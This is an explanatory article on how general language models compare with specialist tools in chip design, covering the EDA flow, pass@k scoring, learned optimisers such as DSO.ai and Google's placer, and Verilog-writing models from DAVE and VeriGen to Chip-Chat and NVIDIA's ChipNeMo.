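# General language models and specialist tools in chip design

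## How a chip is designed, and what "narrow" and "general" mean here

A digital chip is a piece of silicon with transistors, billions of them in the largest chips, wired into circuits that store and change bits. Engineers describe in code what the circuit should do, and a chain of programs turns the code into the shapes that a factory prints in silicon and metal. These programs are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools. Three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, dominate the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). Free programs do many of the same tasks for research and for smaller chips. The developers of one such program, OpenROAD, report that more than 600 designs have reached the point of manufacture through it.

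Some people hope that AI for chip design can stay narrow, so that better chips would not require increasingly general AI. The spread of general language models through chip design seems to be evidence against this, but whether it is depends on which part of the work a model has taken over and on what "narrow" means.

### From specification to factory

A design begins as a specification, a document in ordinary language that sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers translate it into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes a circuit as registers that hold bits and logic that moves data between them at each tick of a clock. The most common language for RTL is Verilog, which SystemVerilog extends. People have mostly done this translation by hand. From there on, EDA engines, which are conventional programs that use fixed algorithms, do most of the computing.

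| Step | What goes in | What comes out | EDA engines for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional verification | RTL, with a test or a property to prove | Pass or fail, with a trace of the failure | Icarus Verilog, Verilator, Xcelium, Questa (simulation); Jasper (proof) |
| Synthesis | RTL, timing constraints, a library of logic cells | Gate-level netlist | Yosys |
| Physical design | Netlist, constraints, cell library, the factory's rules | Placed and routed layout | OpenROAD, Innovus, Fusion Compiler |
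| Timing check | Netlist, constraints, electrical properties of the wires | Time to spare on each path | OpenSTA |
| Layout check | Layout, netlist, the factory's rules | List of violations | KLayout, Magic, Netgen, Calibre |
| Tape-out | Checked layout | Layout file for the factory, usually in the GDSII format | KLayout, Magic |

ocdcpro's *Digital Flow*, an online guide, lists the free engines for each stage. Xcelium, Questa, Jasper, Innovus, Fusion Compiler and Calibre are commercial.

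Functional verification checks that the RTL behaves as specified. For simulation, an engineer writes a testbench, code that feeds inputs to the design and checks the outputs. A proof engine uses logic to cover all possible inputs instead of trying some of them. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) puts verification at roughly 47% of engineering effort, while *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) puts it at up to 70% of the development cycle. Companies put this much work into verification because they can't patch finished silicon the way they patch software. The division bug in Intel's Pentium processor reportedly cost the company about $475 million.

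Synthesis turns the RTL into gates. As *AutoEDA* (2025) describes it, the engine first translates the code into an intermediate graph (in one widely used program, a graph of only AND gates and inverters), then reworks the graph to shorten the longest chains of logic, and finally maps it onto the standard cells that the factory offers. The resulting netlist lists the gates and their connections but not their positions.

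Physical design supplies the positions, and *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five steps. Floorplanning fixes the outline of the chip, the regions for large blocks such as memories, and the pins along the edge. Power planning lays the metal grid that feeds current to the cells. Placement gives every cell a legal location, chosen to keep the wires short. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that brings the clock signal to all registers at nearly the same moment, and routing then assigns the remaining connections to layers of metal. The steps depend heavily on one another. A cramped floorplan may cause no visible problem until the router runs out of room, and then the engineer has to go back to the floorplan. Each round can be slow. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that some tools run for days to weeks.

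Once the wires are in place, a timing engine adds up the delays along the paths between registers and compares each sum with the clock period. If a signal arrives late, the chip will not work at that speed, and someone must move cells, swap them for faster ones or change the RTL. Other engines check that the layout obeys the factory's rules and still matches the netlist. This last round of checks is called sign-off, and sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. A design can pass every check and still be poor, because designers also have to trade off power, performance and area (PPA).

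### A four-bit counter

The teaching example in YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries*, part of the manual for the synthesis engine Yosys, is a 2-bit counter. With four bits instead of two, the design starts as an English sentence: on each rising edge of the clock, the counter returns to zero if reset is high; otherwise it adds one if enable is high and keeps its value if enable is low. In Verilog this becomes:

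```verilog
module counter (input clk, input rst, input en,
                output reg [3:0] count);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst)      count <= 4'd0;
    else if (en)  count <= count + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

The symbol `<=` stores a new value at the clock edge, and `4'd1` is the number one written in four bits. After 15 the counter returns to 0, because four bits can hold nothing larger. A testbench with a single test could look like this:

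```verilog
module test;
  reg clk = 0, rst = 1, en = 0;
  wire [3:0] count;
  counter dut (clk, rst, en, count);
  always #5 clk = ~clk;
  initial begin
    #10 rst = 0; en = 1;   // release reset, start counting
    #30 en = 0;            // stop after three clock edges
    #20 if (count === 4'd3) $display("PASS");
        else $display("FAIL");
    $finish;
  end
endmodule
```

The clock rises every ten time units. The test resets the counter, lets it count for three clock edges, holds it for two more and checks that it reads 3. The design above passes, but so would a faulty design that wraps from 9 to 0, because the counter never goes past 3 in the test. An engineer could try every combination of this circuit's four state bits and two control inputs, since there are only 64. But each additional bit doubles that number, and a real processor has many thousands of register bits, so simulation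 can cover only a sample of the combinations.

Then comes the tool script. One line of it tells Yosys to build the counter's logic from the cells in a given library:

```
abc -liberty mycells.lib
```

YosysHQ's demonstration library holds a buffer, an inverter, a NAND gate, a NOR gate and a flip-flop, the cell that stores one bit. The flip-flop has an area of 18 units and the NAND gate an area of 4. The four-bit counter needs four flip-flops, which take up 72 units before any logic gates are added. The library's flip-flop has no pin for reset or enable, so gates in front of it have to handle both. Yosys writes the result as another Verilog file that lists the cells and their connections, ready for a placement engine.

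Everything up to this point is text: the sentence, the RTL, the test, the script and even the netlist. Liu, Lu and colleagues note that specifications, constraints and assertions (statements of what must always hold in a design) are text too, and give this as the reason language models suit hardware work so well. Physical design also involves text, because engineers control the layout engines with scripts, usually in a small language called Tcl. In one exercise from the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the correct answer is three short Innovus commands that add a safety margin to the clock and data delays.

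The layout, by contrast, is geometry. Youngman and colleagues argue that geometry fits badly into a sequence of words, so language models contribute to the later stages mainly where some text remains, as in scripts, logs, timing reports and estimates of PPA from the RTL. They also warn that a model trained to predict the next word learns what plausible Verilog looks like, and such code can compile, pass a simulation and still hide a timing error. Models also have little hardware code to learn from, since companies keep their designs to themselves and it makes up less than 0.1% of public code.

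### Four kinds of tool

People use the label "AI for chip design" loosely, and some of the tools they compare under it are not AI. The oldest of the tools are EDA engines, such as simulators and routers. They don't learn from data, and they should give the same output for the same input and settings.

A learned optimiser is a program trained to tune part of the design process and nothing else. Synopsys's DSO.ai is the usual example. Layout engines have many settings. DSO.ai chooses values for placement, clock tree and routing, runs the engines, and uses the results to choose better values next time. It learns by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Cadence's Cerebrus does a similar job and carries over what it learned from earlier designs, and neither program needs to interpret a specification.

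General models are language models trained for many tasks rather than specially for hardware, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date. A domain-adapted model is a general model that has been trained further on hardware code, documents or feedback from tools. The best-known example is NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, built on Meta's LLaMA 2. A recent one, *iScript* (2026), was made to write Tcl scripts for physical design.

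The word "specialist" can refer to engines, learned optimisers or domain-adapted models, which causes much confusion. Evidence that a general model writes better Verilog than a domain-adapted one does not show whether the general model could do the work of a router.

Another kind of model, the "large circuit model", may one day learn from netlists and layouts as well as code. *Revolution or Hype?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written for an expert panel at a design-automation conference, discusses the idea. Qiang Xu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong wants language models to capture what the designer intends and circuit models to work out how to build it. Igor Markov of Synopsys is more doubtful. He thinks that circuit models are far less mature than language models, and that generating large gate-level circuits needs abilities that AI did not have at the time.

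### Three senses of "narrow"

A tool can be narrow in its training data, in its ability or in its permitted use. These often come apart.

An optimiser trained only on placement problems is narrow in its training data. Domain-adapted models usually are not, as the CodeGen family used in the *VerilogEval* experiments (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) shows. The first CodeGen model learned from 825 gigabytes of mostly English text. Its developers trained it further on six programming languages to make a second model, and another team then trained that model on about 300 megabytes of Verilog from GitHub and 400 megabytes of textbook material. The last model is called a Verilog model, but its Verilog training set is less than a thousandth the size of the mostly English one.

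Narrowness in ability refers to what a tool can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. An EDA engine has no training data, yet it is about as narrow in ability as software gets. A domain-adapted model is harder to classify. Its extra training adds Verilog but isn't meant to remove English or Python, so how much general ability remains has to be measured and can't be inferred from the label.

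Permitted use is a limit that people set through a licence, a contract, a rule about who gets access, or a restriction in the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a vendor offers a frontier model only inside a verification product, and the harness rejects every request unrelated to chips. This makes the product narrow but leaves the model as general as before. Such a limit lasts only as long as someone enforces it, and there may be nobody able to enforce it on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

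The reverse arrangement also exists. Siemens offers a set of verification agents that, according to Tom's Hardware, work with general coding applications such as Claude Code and Cursor. Here the user's general assistant works with narrow tools.

So a policy that keeps chip-design AI "narrow" could mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not apply to the others. ChipNeMo was built from a general model, which counts against narrow training data but is much weaker evidence about whether a company could restrict what its customers do with such a model.

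### What "displacing" a specialist tool can mean

The plainest meaning is replacement, where the general model does the job and the specialist tool falls out of use. This is a real possibility for domain-adapted models, because they do the same kind of work as general ones, but it looks unlikely for engines. Leon Stok of IBM, another member of the panel in *Revolution or Hype?*, holds that a model's mistakes are unacceptable in sign-off, which requires complete accuracy across billions of transistors and wires. Markov adds that language models handle precise numbers poorly, and that a model that has learned to carry out an algorithm step by step does so far less efficiently than a program written for the purpose. He sees a "protective moat" around the traditional methods in formal verification, synthesis and physical design. Both men work for companies that have long invested in those methods,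 which could influence their views but does not affect whether the efficiency argument is correct.

A general model can also operate the specialist tool. A language model set up to do this is called an agent. It writes the script, starts the engine, reads the log and tries again until it reaches a goal. In the system that Li and colleagues built, one agent types Tcl commands into Innovus while others read the reports, look for the cause of failures and adjust the settings. Innovus still does all of the placing and routing, and probably runs more often than it would for a human engineer. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in verification, where models write the tests and assertions, and conventional simulators and proof engines remain the final check. In both cases the model takes over the engineer's routine work. It may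 also take over the work of the learned optimiser, which has always been to choose settings for an engine. Li and colleagues argue for this when they criticise DSO.ai and Cerebrus for relying on parameters and goals fixed in advance, but they are also recommending a rival system of their own.

Finally, someone can train the general model further to make it a specialist. This approach predates its use in chip design. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's general GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python and called the result Codex. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT models of similar size solved almost none. Starting from a general model made the training faster, but the finished Codex was no better than one trained from scratch, perhaps because there was so much Python to learn from.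 There is far less Verilog, so a hardware specialist has more reason to start from a general model.

A general model could replace a narrow tool, operate one that stays in use, or be trained further into a specialist that is still built from a general model. Reports that general models are "taking over" chip design can refer to any of these, and the three are not equally bad for someone who hopes to keep the field narrow.

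### Scoring the answers: pass@k

Claims that one model is better than another at writing Verilog mostly rest on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Running k answers once and looking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

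where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k answers, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes the counter ten times and three versions are correct, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1, the fraction of choices with no correct version is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only wrong versions, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 8, the score is exactly 1 because only seven versions are wrong. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which gives 0.83 for pass@5, is biased.

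The same model thus scores 0.30 or 0.92 depending on k, so comparing two models means little unless k is the same for both. Pass@1 is closest to the experience of a user who asks once and takes the answer. *HPC-Coder-V2* (2024), a study of models that write parallel programs, notes that papers have moved towards reporting only pass@1 as models have improved. A high k describes a situation in which something can pick out the correct answer. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer each. With a hundred answers each, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among them but 44.5% when the model's own confidence was used, so most of the gain came from having the tests.

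*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the answers are independent draws. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its code breaks this assumption, because its fifth attempt depends on the fourth. An agent's success rate after five rounds is therefore a different quantity from pass@5, even when a table lists the two side by side.

"Correct" means only that the answer passed whatever check the benchmark applied. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA simulate each answer alongside a reference design for up to several thousand clock cycles, with some inputs written by hand and others random. *VeriInteresting* (2026) describes a stricter check, which uses Yosys to test whether the answer and the reference are logically equivalent. This check doesn't depend on the choice of test inputs, so it would catch a counter that wraps at 9 even if a simulation missed it. Youngman and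 colleagues cite a benchmark of realistic designs in which 44.2% of the answers that had passed their testbench failed an equivalence check. They also cite correct designs that took up between 1.11 and 1.38 times the area of a human engineer's version, and pass@k in its usual form counts those as full successes.

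## 2020 to 2023: learned optimisers and the first models that wrote Verilog

In March 2020 Synopsys launched DSO.ai, a learned optimiser, and in April a team at Google described another, which learns where to put the large blocks of a chip. These optimisers worked on the late steps of design, where the goal can be expressed as a number, and chip companies soon used DSO.ai on commercial products. In September three researchers at New York University trained a small language model to turn English sentences into Verilog. At the time, language models had little in common with the optimisers. They started from the written specification, and for nearly three years they produced little beyond textbook exercises.

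### DSO.ai and the search for good settings

Agnesina, Pentapati and Lim write in *A General Framework For VLSI Tool Parameter Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that modern design tools have more than 10,000 settings. Even twenty settings with two options each allow more than a million combinations. A single run can take hours or days, so engineers can try only a few, and they mostly rely on experience and recipes from earlier projects.

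Synopsys (2020) said it took inspiration from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward that it learns to increase. In Go, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward depends on who wins. Synopsys (2021) drew DSO.ai as the same kind of loop in a set of slides. The state is roughly how the design stands after the runs so far. An action is a new choice of inputs, such as tool settings, constraints or the library cells the engine may use. The reward reflects the measurements the engineer wants to improve.

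In Synopsys's example, the goal is the lowest power that doesn't make the timing worse. After each run of the layout engines, the program takes leakage and total negative slack from their reports. Leakage is the power that cells draw even when idle, and total negative slack is the sum of how late all the late signals are. If leakage falls and the slack doesn't get worse, the program learns to favour similar choices. Synopsys (2025) reported that DSO.ai found a solution with 30% lower leakage than the best result of months of manual tuning.

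Most of the other published results also come from Synopsys and its customers. At the launch, a Samsung executive said that DSO.ai had beaten the company's earlier PPA results in as few as three days, where several experts would typically experiment for over a month. Synopsys (2023) reported 100 commercial tape-outs with the tool by February 2023, and said that SK hynix had reduced the size of a chip by up to 5%. These figures are hard to interpret, since the gain depends on how good the settings were beforehand, and a vendor has little reason to publicise its failures. Some independent support comes from Andrew Kahng, an academic at the University of California San Diego, whose *Solvers, Engines, Tools and Flows* (2024) lists DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus among the successes of machine learning in physical design since 2018.

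He classes both tools as "black-box hyperparameter search", which means that the program needs only the settings that went in and the scores that came out. DSO.ai can therefore improve a circuit without information about the circuit's purpose. If the RTL described a counter that wraps at 9 instead of 15, DSO.ai would look for the best way to lay out the faulty counter. Verma (2024), in *DSO.ai*, says that the system tunes the steps of the physical design flow as well as tool settings and constraints. But in every step it only picks values, and the trade site SemiWiki notes that an engineer first has to set the objectives and the search space.

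### Google's placer

The Google program described in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) chooses positions instead of settings. It divides the chip area into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average in the experiments, and places macros one at a time, starting with the largest. Macros are large ready-made blocks such as memories. The state is the netlist, the macros already in place and the next one to place. The action is the choice of a grid cell, excluding cells that are already too full. After the last macro, a conventional method positions the small standard cells in clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected clusters together.

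Only then does the program receive a reward other than zero:

reward = −(a × wirelength + b × congestion)

The weights a and b set the trade-off between the two quantities, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the worst tenth of the grid cells. Wirelength is an estimate. For each wire, the program takes the smallest rectangle around all the points that the wire must join, and adds its width and height:

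(max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

A wire joining (2, 3), (5, 3) and (4, 9) thus counts as 4 + 7 = 11. The real goal is good PPA, but a commercial engine can take many hours to evaluate one layout, and the program needs hundreds of thousands of examples. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore use quick estimates that tend to rise and fall with the real quantities.

They reported that the program matched or beat human experts in under six hours on blocks of Google's own AI chips, and that practice on earlier blocks cut the training time for a new one to an eighth. These results are disputed. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the undisclosed parts of Google's released code, tested it against other placers and described discrepancies between the code and the published method. According to Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026),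 in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, reinforcement-learning placers still often fall short of expert layouts, mainly because their developers reward them for short wires and leave out much of what experts care about.

The placer can only output a grid cell, so it cannot write Verilog or explain a timing failure. To use the method on another design step, engineers would have to define a new state, action and reward and retrain the program. DSO.ai has the same limit, though it can take a wider range of actions. These two tools are the most favourable examples for the hope that chip-design AI can stay narrow. Both are narrow in training data and ability, nobody has to enforce a restriction on their use, and their developers did not need a language model to build them.

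### DAVE: English into Verilog

Optimisers of this kind could not help with the first step, turning a specification into RTL. In *DAVE*, Pearce, Tan and Karri (2020) treated that step as translation from English to Verilog. They started from the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a general model that OpenAI had trained on about eight million web pages. Public Verilog was scarce and uneven in quality, so they wrote sentence templates and had a program fill them with random names and operations. This produced thousands of English tasks, each with a matching Verilog answer.

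One task describes a car with four door sensors that read 0 when a door is open, and a warning light that turns on when its own signal is 0. The light should come on if any door is open. DAVE gave the right answer:

```verilog
assign l = a & b & c & d;
```

The word "any" suggests OR, but the correct operation is AND because all the signals are inverted. DAVE answered 94.8% of the test tasks correctly, including many from templates that Pearce and colleagues had held back from training. They hoped GPT-2's general knowledge of English would help with unfamiliar wording, and it often seems to have helped. But on one unfamiliar template the score fell to 71.5%, almost always because DAVE confused the enable and reset signals. When a prompt combined two to four tasks, DAVE got 52% right with familiar templates and 41.2% with unfamiliar ones.

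Pearce and colleagues also graded DAVE in an unusual way, comparing its text with the template's answer rather than simulating the circuit. A correct answer in a different form would have counted as wrong, although they found no such cases when they checked the errors by hand. The more serious limitation is that the same generator produced both the questions and the answers, so the 94.8% score is weak evidence of how well DAVE would handle specifications that engineers write. Pearce and Karri co-authored two later papers that describe DAVE as unable to generalise to unfamiliar tasks.

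### VeriGen: a specialist beats Codex

The same group then turned to real code. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation*, Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) collected about 50,000 Verilog files from GitHub, excluding duplicates and very long files, and added text from 70 Verilog textbooks, for a total of 400 megabytes. They fine-tuned five existing models, the largest of which was CodeGen with 16 billion parameters. One pass through the data took six days on three graphics processors, which is within the means of a university laboratory.

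The test had 17 classroom-style problems. The easiest was a plain wire, and the hardest included a state machine that recognises the bit sequence 101 and an adder that detects overflow. Each problem came in three versions, ranging from a short comment to something close to pseudo-code, and the researchers checked the answers with testbenches in Icarus Verilog. Their score, which they labelled a form of pass@k, is the share of all answers that passed, so it is closer to pass@1. They reported each model's results at the randomness setting where it scored best.

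Fine-tuning raised the models' average rate of working circuits from 1.09% to 27.0%. The tuned CodeGen reached 41.9%, against 35.4% for code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex. Codex was itself a specialist in software, so beating it means less than beating a general model would. Codex also did better than the tuned CodeGen on the basic and advanced problems when the description was most detailed. On two of the 17 problems, none of the tuned CodeGen's 540 answers passed, and on a third only one did. A typical mistake on an easier problem was a counter that should have run from 1 to 12 and returned to 1, but kept counting past 12.

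OpenAI had withdrawn code-davinci-002 by the time of the extended study, *VeriGen* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023), and the competing models were newer. The table gives the average scores on the 17 problems from both studies. In the 2023 study, each model gave one answer per prompt.

| Model | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B, fine-tuned on Verilog | 41.9% | about 40% |
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | 35.4% | not tested in this round |
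| GPT-3.5-turbo | not tested | about 41% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | about 53% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | not tested | about 30% |

Thakur and colleagues claim in their abstract that their specialist model beat GPT-3.5-turbo by 1.1% overall, but the averages in the body of the paper put it about a point behind. Neither difference means much, because one point is only about half an answer. Each model gave 51 answers, one for each of three versions of 17 problems. GPT-4's 13-point lead is about seven answers, which is some evidence that it was better, though the lead could still be partly luck. With the shortest problem descriptions, GPT-3.5-turbo did about 41% better when the researchers told it to act as a Verilog autocomplete engine instead of a general programming assistant.

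They also tested the models on 164 further problems from HDLBits, a website for learning Verilog, but left out GPT-4 because they had limited access to it. The specialist led in some categories, such as multiplexers (0.653 against 0.54 for GPT-3.5-turbo), and trailed in others. None of the models wrote a correct circuit for Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its neighbours.

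The specialist had advantages besides accuracy. It answered in about two seconds, compared with six for GPT-3.5-turbo and ten for GPT-4, and anyone could download and run it for free. A supplier also couldn't withdraw it, as OpenAI had done with Codex. Many groups used the same method. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review, lists more than twenty Verilog models and the model each started from. DAVE started from GPT-2, VeriGen from CodeGen, and many later models from versions of Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen.

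### Chip-Chat: a processor by conversation

Classroom problems with fixed answers can't show how a model would perform in a real project, where the specification changes along the way. In *Chip-Chat*, by Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2023), an experienced hardware engineer, who was also a co-author, designed an 8-bit processor with the ChatGPT version of GPT-4. The processor was made for Tiny Tapeout, a scheme that puts many small designs on one shared chip, and was limited to 1,000 standard cells, eight input bits and eight output bits.

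GPT-4 wrote all of the processor's Verilog and most of its specification, including the set of 24 instructions. It also wrote an assembler, a program that translates those instructions into bits. The engineer wrote the tests and the wrapper that connects the processor to the rest of the chip. GPT-4 could take in only about 16,000 characters at a time, so the engineer divided the work into separate conversations and copied the growing specification from one to the next.

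The engineer guided GPT-4 closely, sending 125 messages, about 84,000 characters in all, and 65 times discarding an answer and asking it to try again. The control unit, which controls the other parts in each cycle, took eleven attempts, and the accepted version still lacked some signals, which were added through later messages. Simulation also showed that a shift register failed when it was one bit wide and that a jump instruction skipped too few steps to be useful. GPT-4 could repair such faults once the engineer had found and described them. Of the 65 restarts, 57 came in the first eight topics, and Blocklove and colleagues attribute the later decline to the engineer's growing experience with the model.

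GPT-4 did much worse at verification. It repeatedly failed to produce plausible testbenches, and many of those it wrote did not compile. The human guiding the model therefore also supplied nearly all the evidence that the design worked. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had seen too few good public examples of testbenches.

Blocklove and colleagues sent the finished layout for manufacture in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, and believed it was the first tape-out with hardware code written entirely by AI. They tested all 24 instructions in simulation and on an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire to act as another circuit. Their speed and power figures are estimates, and they report no measurements from a manufactured chip. The message limit alone stretched the work to about 23 hours of access to GPT-4. The experiment had no comparison group, and nobody measured how long the same engineer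 would have needed without the model. They call the model a "force multiplier" for an expert and thought it was unlikely to produce such designs unaided.

### The view in mid-2023

By this point, Chip-Chat had given good evidence that general models, or at least GPT-4, could help with a real design only if an expert guided them closely. It was also reasonable to think that small specialists did better on Verilog benchmarks, though the evidence for this was already weak. It rested mainly on the victory over Codex, and GPT-4 had come out ahead on the same 17 problems. But few researchers had enough access to GPT-4 to test it widely, and the larger benchmark by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, with 156 problems, appeared only in September. Specialists could also reasonably be expected to improve, because the university models had learned from a few hundred megabytes of public code, whereas a chip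 company could use its own private designs and documents, as NVIDIA soon did with ChipNeMo.

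## ChipNeMo, 2023 to 2024: the case for a specialist language model

In October 2023 NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, announced ChipNeMo, a family of language models that the company had trained on its own RTL, tests, manuals and bug reports. For the paper *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) asked NVIDIA's design teams what they might use a language model for and chose three applications, none of which writes RTL: a chatbot that answers engineers' questions, a generator of scripts for EDA tools, and a program that summarises bug reports. Internal studies had found that debugging and checklist work took up to 60% of a typical chip designer's time, and much of that time is spent finding out things that colleagues already know.

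The first version of the ChipNeMo paper, from October 2023, argues that a small specialist model can match a general model up to five times its size. The April 2024 revision argues that a large specialist can beat GPT-4, then the leading general model.

### How NVIDIA trained it

Liu and colleagues started from LLaMA2, Meta's open-weight general model, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Merritt, in *Silicon Volley*, NVIDIA's announcement of the work, instead describes starting from an NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters, so the company seems to have tried more than one base model.

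The researchers first extended LLaMA2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model reads it. Few of LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens suit hardware code, so the researchers trained a second tokenizer on chip data and added about 9,000 of its tokens that LLaMA2 lacked and that rarely occur in ordinary text. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. A new token's embedding started as the average of the embeddings of its old pieces. If LLaMA2 had previously split `posedge` into `pos` and `edge`, for example, the new token's embedding would start halfway between theirs. The larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens needed for chip text by only 1.6% to 3.3% and made almost no difference to accuracy.

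The next step, domain-adaptive pretraining, mattered far more. It continues the model's original training, next-token prediction, on text about one field. ChipNeMo was trained on about 24 billion tokens, 91% of them from inside NVIDIA. Design source code made up 47% of the collected text, but the researchers cut its share of the training to 24.5%. They raised the share of documentation from 17.8% to 34%, partly by training on the same documents two to four times. The remaining 9% of the tokens came from Wikipedia and public GitHub code, to help the model keep its general abilities.

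This training has to change the model enough to teach it the new material without damaging its existing abilities. When the researchers made each training step sixty times larger, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on NVIDIA's chip tests fell from 49.8 to 25.5, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 44.6 to 26.6. LoRA, which uses less computation by freezing the model and training a small add-on, raised the 13-billion-parameter model's chip average from 47.1 to only 49.6, while training all the parameters raised it to 57.7.

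After this the model could continue a text but not hold a conversation. The researchers therefore trained it on 128,000 general examples of instructions and answers, plus 1,430 that NVIDIA's experts wrote about designs, scripts and bugs. In the revision they mostly used SteerLM instead. In this method, a separate model rates example answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and ChipNeMo learns to write answers with a requested rating.

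Finally, ChipNeMo adds a search system for retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant passages in a collection of documents and putting them in the prompt next to the question. To improve the search model, the team picked passages at random from NVIDIA's documents and had a language model write a question that each one answers. They then added similar passages that did not contain the answer, so that the search model would learn to tell them apart. Training on about 3,000 such examples made the search model twice as accurate as before and 30% better than a standard alternative.

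The 70-billion model needed 20,500 hours on an A100, an NVIDIA processor for AI, for the continued pretraining and another 840 for the instruction tuning. NVIDIA used 128 of these processors, so the training took about a week. The 7-billion model took about 2,700 hours and the 13-billion model 5,100. NVIDIA could train the 70-billion model this quickly because it started from LLaMA2-70B, which Meta had already trained for 1.72 million hours; the specialist training added slightly more than 1% to that.

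### October 2023: a small specialist against a larger general model

For the chatbot test, NVIDIA's designers wrote 88 questions about specifications, testbenches and the company's build system, and people graded the answers out of ten. With retrieved passages in the prompt, ChipNeMo-13B scored 7.4, the same as LLaMA2-70B-Chat, a general model five times its size. LLaMA2-13B, given the same general chat training as ChipNeMo, scored 1.25 points lower. Without the passages, LLaMA2-70B-Chat scored less than half as much as ChipNeMo-13B, which had learned some of the answers in training.

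The script test covered two tools. One was a private Python library for examining and editing designs, with 150 easy tasks, 30 medium and 10 hard. The other was a commercial timing analyser that engineers control in Tcl, with 10 hard tasks. A program checked the easy and medium scripts, and engineers graded the hard ones. For the hard tasks, the researchers described the necessary functions in the prompt. With this help, LLaMA2-70B did better than most of the other models on the Python tasks but poorly on the Tcl ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that its original training data contained plenty of Python and very little Tcl. If so, general skill can make up for a lack of training on a private library, provided that the prompt describes the necessary functions and the language is common.

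People rated the models' summaries of 40 bug reports, and their suggestions of who should fix each bug, on a seven-point scale. ChipNeMo-13B beat the LLaMA2 model of the same size by 0.61 to 1.09 points, but the larger general model, LLaMA2-70B-Chat, beat ChipNeMo-13B on all three ratings. Merritt reports that the bug tool was the best received of the three applications at NVIDIA, even though the case for a specialist model was weakest there.

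The first version of the ChipNeMo paper therefore argued mostly from cost. It cites an estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters costs 8 to 12 times less to run than one with 62 billion, and ChipNeMo-13B fits on a single A100. The paper recommends a small specialist to companies that have billions of tokens of their own text and tasks that rarely appear in public text, such as writing code for a private library. This advice is sensible but applies to few companies.

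### April 2024: ChipNeMo-70B against GPT-4

In the revision, Liu and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model for all three applications and added GPT-4 to the comparison. Using a model this large weakened the argument from size, since a 70-billion-parameter specialist costs about as much to run as the general model it came from. They also tested all three sizes on multiple-choice questions and public benchmarks. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives LLaMA2's score and then ChipNeMo's, in per cent.

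| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own designs (94 questions) | 41.1 → 57.5 | 43.6 → 67.9 | 52.3 → 76.6 | 58.4 |
| Scripts for EDA tools (74) | 42.0 → 49.3 | 49.6 → 56.3 | 64.9 → 73.9 | 77.4 |
| Bug reports (70) | 42.2 → 42.8 | 39.7 → 50.1 | 56.9 → 65.8 | 63.4 |
| General circuit design (227) | 47.9 → 49.5 | 55.5 → 56.8 | 67.0 → 71.7 | 79.0 |
| Writing Verilog (VerilogEval-Human) | 3.8 → 8.3 | 9.0 → 22.4 | 30.8 → 27.6 | 43.5 |
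| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.7 → 44.6 | 55.4 → 53.4 | 68.6 → 69.4 | 86.4 |

ChipNeMo's largest gains are on questions about NVIDIA's own designs, where the 70-billion-parameter model scored 18 points higher than GPT-4. On general circuit design, which textbooks cover, it scored 7 points lower. GPT-4 also led on two of the four multiple-choice tests, so the claim in the paper's introduction that ChipNeMo dramatically outperforms all the unadapted models on these tests is true of LLaMA2 but not of GPT-4.

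On the version of VerilogEval with descriptions written by people, ChipNeMo-70B solved about five fewer of the 156 problems than the LLaMA2 model it came from, a difference that could be chance. But the smaller models improved, so the 70B LLaMA2 model had probably already learned most of what NVIDIA's training could teach it about Verilog.

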